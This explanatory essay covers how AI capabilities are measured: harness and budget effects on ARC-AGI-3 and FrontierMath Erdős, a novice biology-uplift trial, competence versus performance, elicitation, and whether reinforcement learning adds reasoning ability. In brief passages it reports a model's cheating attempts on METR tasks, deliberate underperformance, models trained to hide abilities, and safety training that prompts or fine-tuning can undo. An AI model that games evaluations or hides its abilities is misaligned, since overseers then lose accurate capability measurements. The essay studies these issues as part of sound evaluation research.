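ARC Prize drew a different conclusion and now reports separate, labeled scores for the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It uses the first to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the second to see how a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person can, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It describes Astra as a step change but does not claim that Astra is AGI. OpenAI, in its announcement, cited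 the 99.9% and said that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

Almost at once, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this mistake and admits that The Next Web made it too. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. This is still a very large gain, but the popular comparison also credited the model with improvements that came from a better scaffold.

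A target should also state whether safeguards are on, because a filter that blocks an answer can turn a success into a failure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

### The budget

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised them, and Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model could spend up to $300 and 72 hours on each conjecture, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

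Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000 and all attempts together cost over $220,000. That is about $10,000 per resolved conjecture in the fixed-budget run and over $44,000 overall. Astra would miss a target of resolving four conjectures with one $300 attempt at each, but would meet it if the target allowed everything Epoch AI tried.

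It would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase from two to five to larger budgets. Epoch AI also changed the agent's configuration and tried many conjectures several times, and repeated attempts can find a solution that one attempt misses. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

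Astra proved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts each. If its real chance on each attempt was one in three, it would succeed at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. A target that allows three attempts is therefore much easier to meet than one that allows a single attempt, even if the spending limit per attempt is the same. The spending limit mattered too, because the only successful attempts at these two conjectures cost $363 and $617, and both would have failed with a limit of $300. The AI Security Institute has also found gains from larger budgets in cybersecurity tests.

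Even an exact budget can leave a result open to dispute. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the benchmark, so the software calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. In that run, Astra disproved a conjecture about sets of whole numbers that dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom later calculated that this had cost $405 at the real prices, which was over budget, so they did not count it. If Astra had been 26% cheaper, the disproof would have been within budget and the model's score would have been three. Recalculating the cost does not fully correct the error, because the model was shown the wrong balance during the run. When it had really spent $300, the tool that reported its remaining budget showed about $140 left, and the model might have worked differently if it had been shown the correct balance.

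Meeting the success condition also uses up some of the budget. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. Writing the result in Lean later took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library. A score of 3% at $300 therefore measures the ability to find and formalise proofs for that price, and could substantially understate the model's mathematical ability.

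By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists outside solutions for context but keeps them separate from the benchmark scores because they did not come from runs under its fixed conditions.

### The user

In all these tests, the evaluators gave the model a task and scored its output. Many targets instead concern what a person can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.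 Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to carry out laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the novices' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. There were also signs of a modest benefit. The language-model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant, and its members tended to get further through the steps. In an unplanned analysis that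 pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

By then, leading language models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The novices did much worse than an evaluator might have expected from those tests alone. They had to decide what to ask, recognise wrong answers and do the physical work themselves. When the novices had to select DNA fragments and reagents, the models frequently suggested incorrect ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that the models were less useful because accurate answers were hard to elicit.

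An expert could have asked more precise questions, noticed the errors and tried again. The trial therefore measured what novices could get from the models over eight weeks, which may be much less than the models could provide. The 5.2% does not establish that the models lacked the necessary knowledge.

For some targets, the right thing to measure is what novices can get from a model. The lower weapons thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic concern people with a basic technical background, so an evaluation where specialists write every prompt could overstate the risk from that group. Even for this purpose, the trial is limited because a determined novice might spend longer than eight weeks and the models are now more than a year old. A threshold for expert teams would need a different trial.

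Harding and Sharadin similarly separate what a model can do from what its users can do with it. They point out that inexperienced programmers might create malware with a model that could not create it alone. The choice of user can therefore raise the measured ability as well as lower it.

### Identical conditions or the best for each model

The argument over ARC-AGI-3 is an example of a wider disagreement about how to compare models. One approach is to give every model the same prompt, scaffold and budget, so that a difference in scores can't come from a difference in treatment. The other is to find the conditions in which each model does best.

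Harding and Sharadin favour the second approach. They base their argument on the distinction between competence (what someone or something can do) and performance (what they do on a given occasion). Kevin, an expert at detecting forgeries, keeps that ability in dim light, although he may make more mistakes. If another expert sees better in the dark, testing both in the same dim room would underrate Kevin. Models differ in architecture and training, so giving them all the same prompt may hold some back more than others and make the comparison unfair.

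HELM, a 2022 framework for comparing language models, varied some conditions between models but kept the prompts the same. Its designers knew that other prompts would produce better results and might change the ranking, but argued that prompts are part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what its users can do. But HELM's choice is reasonable for a buyer whose staff will type ordinary questions, because that buyer wants to know what the users can do.

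An evaluator who searches for the best conditions can rig them, most simply by putting the answer in the prompt for the model to repeat. Harding and Sharadin would exclude such prompts by counting only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, a condition that comes from their wider analysis of ability. In their example, the evaluator uses the prompt to tell the model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer, but it should still output 57 if the evaluator changes 23 to 24, which would show that it wasn't adding.

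This check works well for arithmetic but is harder to apply to a long software project, where almost any change to the instructions may change the work. It can also leave very little data. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts were arguably not attempts at the tasks METR had set, so under Harding and Sharadin's rule they would be discarded. When METR discarded them, it got the interval that ends at 11,400 hours.

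A practical objection to searching for each model's best conditions is that nobody knows when the search is complete. A developer knows its own model far better than an outside evaluator, and a rich developer can try many more prompts than a poor one, so a comparison of best scores may partly measure who searched harder. An evaluator could reduce this problem by tuning every model the same amount and testing the final settings on a held-out set, but the developer would still have an advantage from knowing its model better.

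Identical conditions can also favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards it is likely to lower their scores more than those of models that never relied on it. The evaluator also has to decide what should be identical. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model $300, which buys fewer tokens from an expensive model than from a cheap one. If they had given every model the same number of tokens, they would have ignored the difference in cost, which matters to customers.

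In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators always to score different models' outputs by the same criteria, but lets them decide how far to standardise the prompts and settings that produce those outputs. Evaluators should keep a prompt constant if they want to know whether it suits one model better than another, but may need to adapt it to find out what each model is capable of.

This is sensible, and it leaves less to argue about than the two camps suggest. Most capability targets concern one system. To decide whether that system can do a day of software work, an evaluator only needs to test it under the conditions the target specifies, without testing a rival the same way. Identical conditions matter when the target is a comparison, such as "better than last year's model", or when somebody wants to track progress over time. Even then, the evaluator can publish both results,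 as ARC Prize does.

### A day of software work

The table turns "can do a day of software work" into a full specification, first for a company that wants a coding agent and then for a developer that treats the same ability as a warning sign of automated AI research. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Performance target | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 jobs, chosen at random from those that took the company's engineers six to ten hours last year | 200 jobs of the same length from AI research teams |
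| Success condition | The code passes hidden tests and an engineer would accept it; cheating counts as failure | The code passes hidden tests; if the model cheats, evaluators fix the loophole and repeat the attempt |
| Reliability | 80% of jobs in one attempt | 50% of jobs in at least one of ten attempts |
| Scaffold | The agent as the company will run it, with its usual memory settings and safeguards | The best scaffold the evaluators can build or obtain, with safeguards off |
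| Budget | $50 and eight hours per job | $5,000 and two weeks per job, across all ten attempts |
| User | An engineer who describes the job once and then gives no help | An expert who plans the work and corrects the model between attempts |

The company must also decide how to treat sampling error. It could count the target as met if the whole 95% confidence interval is at or above 80%, and as missed if the whole interval is below 80%. By the usual approximation, an agent that completes 170 or more of the 200 jobs meets the target, and one that completes 147 or fewer misses it. For any result in between, the company would need to test the agent on more jobs before deciding.

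## When does a model have an ability that it does not show?

Suppose the company's coding agent completes only 140 of the 200 jobs and misses its target. An engineer might still insist that the underlying model can do the work and would have done it with a better prompt. This is a claim about conditions nobody tested. People make the same kind of claim when they say a developer missed an ability its model "had", so it matters what having an ability means.

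### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists trace the distinction between competence and performance to the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 work. A fluent speaker who stumbles over a sentence when tired still knows the language, so poor performance doesn't prove a lack of competence.

Harding and Sharadin locate a language model's competence in its weights and architecture. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the scaffold and the method of choosing each next token. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, which suits current practice because evaluators often vary the rest while keeping the weights fixed. If some feature stayed the same in every evaluation, they would count it as part of the model, and they think a complex enough scaffold may amount to a new model.

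A model's performance can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. Adding worked examples to a prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning often raises scores. Mirchandani and colleagues (2023, cited in Harding and Sharadin) significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how they divided the input into tokens. It would be odd to say that the models had gained an ability, since nobody had altered them.

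Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine-learning researchers work with a simple view of ability, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. The word "reliably" excludes flukes. To show why it is needed, they imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM could answer any question correctly by chance, but nobody would conclude that it can do mathematics.

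### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Harding and Sharadin think this view is too generous, even with the word "reliably" in it. Kevin, their vase expert, might have memorised which vases in the test are forgeries. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries might happen to be the battered ones. In either case, he would get nearly every answer right without being able to detect a forgery.

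Models can score well on a test by memorising answers or using shortcuts, without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of cause-and-effect pairs, so its score on those pairs was poor evidence that it could reason about causes. McCoy and colleagues (2019) studied BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Three shortcuts largely explained its high scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, so that "the cat chased the dog" would follow from "the dog chased the cat". BERT did much worse when the researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

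Lucky guesses are easier to deal with than memorised answers because a longer test makes a high score from guessing unlikely. Someone who guesses on ten questions with four options each has less than one chance in a million of getting them all right. A longer test does not protect against memorised answers if the extra questions were also in the training data.

### The conditional analysis

Since G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, philosophers have analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can do X if she would do X if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to models. To avoid assuming that models have intentions, they replace trying with a claim about what best explains the model's output. On their account, a model can do X if and only if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing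 X. They use "trying to do X" as shorthand for cases where that is the best explanation.

An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to do X by changing the input. If it is, its output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters for X, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter for X. The table applies this test to three prompts that could all produce the answer 57, and shows the results that Harding and Sharadin would expect.

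| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Output changes | Output stays at 57 | Yes |
| An order to output 57 whatever the question, then the same sum | Output stays at 57 | Output stays at 57 | No |
| An order to output a random number from 50 to 60, then the same sum | Output may change, but at random | Output may change at random | No |

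The evaluator can also test the rival explanation by changing the number in the order. If the model is only obeying the order to output 57, it should output 61 when ordered to output 61.

A model can try a task and fail. If it answers 67 to the first question, and 68 when 23 becomes 24, it seems to be adding and making a consistent mistake. Those answers are failed attempts, which are evidence against the ability. A refusal is not an attempt, so it isn't evidence either way.

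Harding and Sharadin turn the account into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and write many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts and sampling settings.
3. Run every question under every set of conditions.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs are attempts at X, and throw away the others.
5. Check how often the remaining outputs succeed under each set. If the model succeeds reliably under any of them, it can do X.

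By this definition, the model can't do X if no such set of conditions exists. But an evaluator who has tried five prompts can't rule out that another would work.

The fourth step can make an enormous difference to a score. If every genuine success is also an attempt, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Suppose a model refuses 180 of 200 questions about security flaws and answers 18 of the other 20 correctly. It scores 9% overall but succeeds in 90% of its attempts. The 9% is the relevant figure for how often the model will help a customer, but Harding and Sharadin's account uses the 90%.

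### Models that nobody can see into

The test for trying relies entirely on behaviour, and different processes can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists testing people can assume a good deal about how human minds work, but evaluators can't assume the same about a language model. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test could never separate two abilities that produce identical outputs in all conditions. For example, it couldn't distinguish real understanding of a text from a perfect imitation based on which words tend to occur together.

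Whether an ability rests on memorisation matters less for capability targets than it may seem. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would say he can detect Ming forgeries. They also allow for narrower abilities. If an auction house shows Kevin only vases he has memorised, he can do that job, although he lacks the general skill. Similarly, a model that recites a memorised recipe for a weapon is no safer than one that worked it out.

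A more serious difficulty is that evaluators can't always tell which changes to the input should affect the output. This is obvious in arithmetic, but in translation almost any change to the original sentence should change the result, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Rewording a question is a common check for memorised answers, but nobody knows how much rewording is enough, especially when the developer keeps the training data secret. Harding and Sharadin think that evaluators will sometimes have to alter the model's internal representations and observe how its output changes.

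### Models that rarely try

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns their preferences, and training rewards the outputs the second model scores highly. Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most abilities, this makes the model try less often without making it less capable when it does try. They point out that the training changes the model relatively little, and that carefully chosen prompts or a little further fine-tuning can bring the harmful behaviour back.

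They use the same distinction to explain why different prompts help. Worked examples mainly get the model to attempt the right task. Asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

If a model rarely attempts a task, the evaluator has little evidence of how well it can do it. The 18 successes in 20 attempts above are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The 20 questions the model answered may also have been easier than the 180 it refused, in which case the 90% is too high. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any ability that a model attempts on only a narrow range of questions. Deliberate underperformance makes ability even harder to measure, because a wrong answer given on purpose can look like an honest attempt.

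If the training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. But most people would say that the training had removed the ability, so the analysis seems to give the wrong answer. Philosophers know this problem from human abilities. Someone might be able to dance, yet only flail when she tries to, because trying makes her nervous. One repair is to require that there is something else she could try to do, perhaps just following the music, that would result in her dancing.

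Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt this repair. For a language model, they would measure an action's availability by the probability that the model produces text that performs it. Availability then becomes a matter of degree, and a model that would attempt something once in a billion requests barely has the ability for practical purposes.

A safeguard outside the weights does not change what the model can do. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the product would lack the harmful ability but the model would still have it, and anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

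### How much help the conditions may contain

The test for trying rules out a prompt that contains the answer, but not one that contains nine tenths of a proof and asks for the rest. The model's output would still respond to the right changes, and the final steps would be its own. Success on such a prompt is good evidence that the model can finish the proof, which is a weaker claim than that it can find the whole proof itself.

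*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) offers a way to separate these claims. It divides a task into parts, some of which depend on others, and measures performance on each part with no help, with correct answers to the earlier parts, and with false answers to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has to read figures from a chart and then say which year had the fastest growth. If it succeeds 30% of the time alone and 85% of the time when given the correct figures, it can compare growth rates but usually misreads the chart. A user who could read the chart would get most of the benefit of the 85% success rate, so the person setting a target has to decide how much information such users will supply.

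Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who study how to transfer capabilities between models, look at average performance rather than performance under the best conditions. They say a model has a capability only if its average over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with one prompt and 10% of the time with each of nine others averages 18%. If the baseline were 25%, the model would lack the capability by their definition but have it by Harding and Sharadin's.

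*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It warns against inferring a missing capability from one failed item, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. The paper is about choosing training data, and developers doing that want to know where a model is usually weak.

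For a risk threshold, an average over prompts is dangerous, because an attacker who finds the one good prompt can use it every time.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's account it produces a different model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. A success after fine-tuning therefore directly shows only what the new model can do. This strictness is reasonable because, if evaluators could fine-tune without limit and credit the original model with the result, a network with random weights would count as having every ability that training could give it.

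But Harding and Sharadin also allow fine-tuning as indirect evidence. If fine-tuning brings out an ability with very little computing power compared with the original training, the original model probably had the ability already. They suggest that the amount of computing power needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability latent if prompts or adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. This distinction is clear but probably too strict. A developer could put the same twenty worked examples into a prompt or a short fine-tuning run, and it would be strange to say that the examples revealed an ability when used in the prompt but taught it when used for fine-tuning.

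#### How few examples suffice

Counting examples rests on the intuition that a model which already has an ability should need only a little training to show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turn this intuition into a measurement in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They begin with the problem that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, since both may produce a score of zero. Both scores may also rise with training, but a model with the hidden ability should have to learn less to get there.

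Their measure uses loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. If the probability is $q$, the loss in bits is $-\log_2 q$. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on training example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and let $L$ be the average loss on new examples after training has finished. With $n$ examples, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL$$

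It estimates how much useful information the model took from the examples by adding up how much worse the model did while learning from them than at the end.

Suppose that two models train on 1,000 questions with four options each. Both begin by guessing, which gives a loss of two bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits. The first model drops to 0.2 after ten questions. Its losses add up to 218 bits, and subtracting $1{,}000 \times 0.2 = 200$ leaves 18. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.1 bits, so its total is $1{,}100 - 200 = 900$. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed fifty times as much, which suggests that training taught it an ability that the first model already had and only needed elicited.

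Whether an ability is latent or has to be taught matters for safety because it determines who could obtain it. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources might bring out a latent ability with very little data and computing power. Teaching a model a new ability is harder, and the difficulty is easier to predict.

The measure doesn't draw a sharp line between teaching a model an ability and revealing one it already has. Someone would still have to decide how many bits count as teaching, and the result depends on the training method as well as the model. A model may also improve quickly at first just because it has learned the required answer format. Donoway and colleagues also point out that a single example can remove a lot of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. For instance, a model might know 1,024 codes but not which of them a test uses. One example could provide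 the ten bits needed to identify the code, and the model could then decode everything else. It is not clear whether the example taught the model something or revealed what it could do, and for most purposes the distinction hardly matters.

#### How little of the model changes

A related idea is that a small change to a model's weights can't have added much ability. Striking evidence for this comes from an experiment that didn't change the weights at all. Balasubramanian and colleagues recorded how a 4-billion-parameter model's internal activity on a small set of prompts differed before and after post-training (the training that usually follows a model's initial training). They converted this difference to fit a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been post-trained, and added it to that model's internal activity as it worked. The larger model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose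 from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for its post-trained version.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens abilities that the larger model already has. It seems unlikely that adding a few directions from a smaller model taught the larger one mathematics. However, the smaller model had received extra training, and the researchers adjusted settings such as the method's strength on a separate set of questions.

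Counting changed parameters is less convincing when many have changed. Fine-tuning 0.1% of a model with 8 billion parameters still alters 8 million numbers, so the training could easily have added something new. Donoway and colleagues' measure is more informative here as well, because dividing it by the number of adjusted parameters shows how much each has absorbed on average.

#### Whether correct answers had already appeared

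A more direct check is to ask the original model the same question many times and calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model with $p = 0.01$ would almost always fail a single-attempt test, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. That chance falls to about 23% for $p = 0.001$ and about 2.5% for $p = 0.0001$.

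In practice, researchers make $n$ attempts at a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the number $c$ that are correct. They then estimate pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct answer. If one attempt in four is correct, half of the possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%.

When $k$ is large, a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common AI benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Correct computer programs are much harder to guess because they have to pass every test. With an astronomically large $k$, even UNIFORM would eventually produce a correct proof, so success in repeated sampling is evidence of ability only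 if $k$ is modest and the reasoning is sound.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The largest dispute about whether training reveals abilities or teaches them concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use to make models better at mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Scores often rise sharply, but researchers disagree about whether the model has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before or has only become more reliable at problems it already solved sometimes.

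Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at solving problems they can already solve. They compared base models with versions trained this way on mathematics, programming and visual problems, using the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

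The table gives the results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems that Yue and colleagues kept out of its training.

| Stage of training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among the programming problems listed individually, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

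Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the correct answers were lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read every correct solution to the hardest problems that remained. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and the model had produced at least one sound argument for five of the other six. The trained model had solved six, with a sound argument for four. The numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole result.

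For contrast, they tested a distilled model, meaning one trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. It beat its base model no matter how many attempts they allowed. They conclude that distillation can teach new ways of reasoning, and that current reinforcement learning doesn't.

The claim that base models always outperform their trained versions given enough attempts is somewhat too strong, even based on the figures in the paper that makes it. In a comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the base model solved 96.2% within 256 attempts, and the six trained models solved between 96.4% and 97.4%. The differences are tiny and all the scores are close to 100%, so this doesn't overturn the paper's main finding, but it suggests that the training sometimes leaves the range of solvable problems about the same instead of narrowing it.

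#### The case for new abilities

This training might be unable to add anything, because if none of the model's attempts at a problem is correct, there is nothing to reward and the model can't learn from that problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which is that a hard problem may consist of several easier steps on which the model can earn rewards.

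Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.0024. If training on single steps raises 0.3 to 0.7, this rises to $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. By improving at steps it could already do, the model goes from almost never solving the problem to solving it in about one attempt in six.

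To test this, Wang and colleagues invented puzzles that the models were very unlikely to have seen. One imitates a three-rotor cipher machine. The model combines two sets of letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. The team trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step puzzles, then tested them on 800 puzzles with two to five steps. Before training, the models failed some of these puzzles in all 128 attempts. Afterwards, they solved 22.6% of those puzzles in at least one attempt in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Accuracy on individual steps also predicted accuracy on whole puzzles fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some skills they had already mastered.

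Wang and colleagues say that a model lacks an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, so they count the newly solvable puzzles as new abilities. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. In their own five-step example, the untrained model would have only about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, but about a 92% chance in 1,024. A researcher with a larger budget would probably have found that the untrained model already had the ability. The argument is stronger when there are more steps or each step is less reliable. If the model got each of five steps right only one time in ten, it would need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of one success, and few people would call that an ability.

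The two groups disagree less about what the training does than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that it may add no new knowledge and works by strengthening existing skills. They differ from Yue and colleagues over whether a reliable combination of old skills is a new ability. Yuan and colleagues (2025) are among those who side with Wang and colleagues, arguing that models learn new skills by composing old ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers Yue and colleagues' question in its title.

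#### One word, and four per cent of the words

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigate where the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. Their 4-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems per attempt before reinforcement learning and 19.3% after it. They then changed how the model from before reinforcement learning generated its answers, to see how much of the gain they could recover.

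The trained model habitually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, an increase equal to about 35% of the full gain. This part of the improvement looks like elicitation, since any user could supply a single word that contains no information about the problem.

Next, they ran both models together. At each point they compared the two models' most likely tokens and used the trained model's token where the two differed. Otherwise the untrained model continued as usual, and it wrote about 96% of the text. The score rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain. The trained model's tokens also affected all the text that followed them, and the answers became nearly twice as long.

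The untrained model may still have lacked much of the ability. A trained model made its choices at the decisive points, and knowing what to write there may be most of what it takes to solve a hard problem. A chess player who needs a grandmaster to choose one move in twenty-five is not a grandmaster. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't replace the borrowed choices with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider. When they used the untrained model's own most probable token at the same points, the score reached only 14.7%.

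Another version of the reliability theory is that training only makes a model favour answers that were already likely. If so, exaggerating the model's existing preferences should have the same effect as training. A sampling method that does this brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems. But it also ended more often in repetition or without a final answer, so this result counts against the particular method more than against the theory.

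The evidence supports one claim by Yue and colleagues, that much of the improvement on ordinary benchmarks comes from models succeeding more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. It doesn't establish that reinforcement learning can never do more. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and those of Wang and Zhang and their colleagues were smaller still. All are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so longer or more varied training might have different effects.

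### What it means to miss an ability

In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer with a risk threshold of 65 security tasks found that its model solved 55. Suppose someone gets the same model to solve 70 after its release. Whether the developer missed an ability that the model "had" depends on how that person did it.

If a better prompt was enough to make the model succeed, the model had the ability. Harding and Sharadin's account supports this, as long as the prompt didn't contain the solutions and the developer tested the same weights. Under Balasubramanian and colleagues' definition, the model might not have had the ability if most other prompts still fail. But the developer set the threshold because of what attackers could do, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

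If a person makes 256 attempts at each task, whether the model has the ability depends on whether anyone can recognise a success, which pass@k does not measure. An attacker can run each piece of attack code and keep the one that works, so a 1% success rate is a real ability for anyone who can make enough attempts. A novice who asks for laboratory advice 256 times and can't tell the correct answer from the others has gained very little.

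If a model shows an ability after fine-tuning on only twenty examples, that would be strong, though indirect, evidence that it already had the ability. Researchers can test how reliable such evidence is by using models they deliberately trained to hide an ability. If the fine-tuning instead used 100,000 solutions written by experts or by a stronger model, it probably taught the model something, and it would be wrong to say the developer had overlooked an existing ability. The developer may still have misjudged how easily someone could add the ability, which matters a great deal if anyone can download the weights.

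The dispute over reinforcement learning affects what the developer should have looked for. If Yue and colleagues are right about these tasks, the model already had the ability before the extra training, and the developer could have found it by making a few hundred attempts per task. If Wang and colleagues are right, the model couldn't yet do the tasks, and no practical number of attempts would have shown otherwise. The developer could still have tested each step separately. If it had found that the model got each of five steps right about 30% of the time, it would have had reason to expect that a moderate improvement in each would bring the whole task within reach.

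## How is elicitation done, and how much does it change a result?

An evaluator who doesn't want to miss an ability has to search for the conditions that bring it out. In published procedures, the evaluator runs the test, finds out why the model failed, fixes whatever looks fixable, and tests again. METR (2024) set out an early version in its guidelines for capability elicitation, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a checklist for its own researchers. NIST's draft guidance and the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cover similar topics for outside testers, and the Network still refers people who test agents to METR's protocol.

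### From the baseline to the final run

The evaluator first divides the test items into three groups that don't overlap. The Network suggests two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final result. Nobody should look at the final group until tuning is over.

On a small test, this split leaves too few tasks for a precise final score. Suppose the developer with 100 security tasks keeps 22 for the final run, and the model's true success rate is 70%. The standard error is almost 10 points, so the developer can't say with confidence whether the model is above a risk threshold of 65%. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters. An evaluator with thousands of items can therefore tune on a smaller share of them, while one with 100 probably needs to write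 more.

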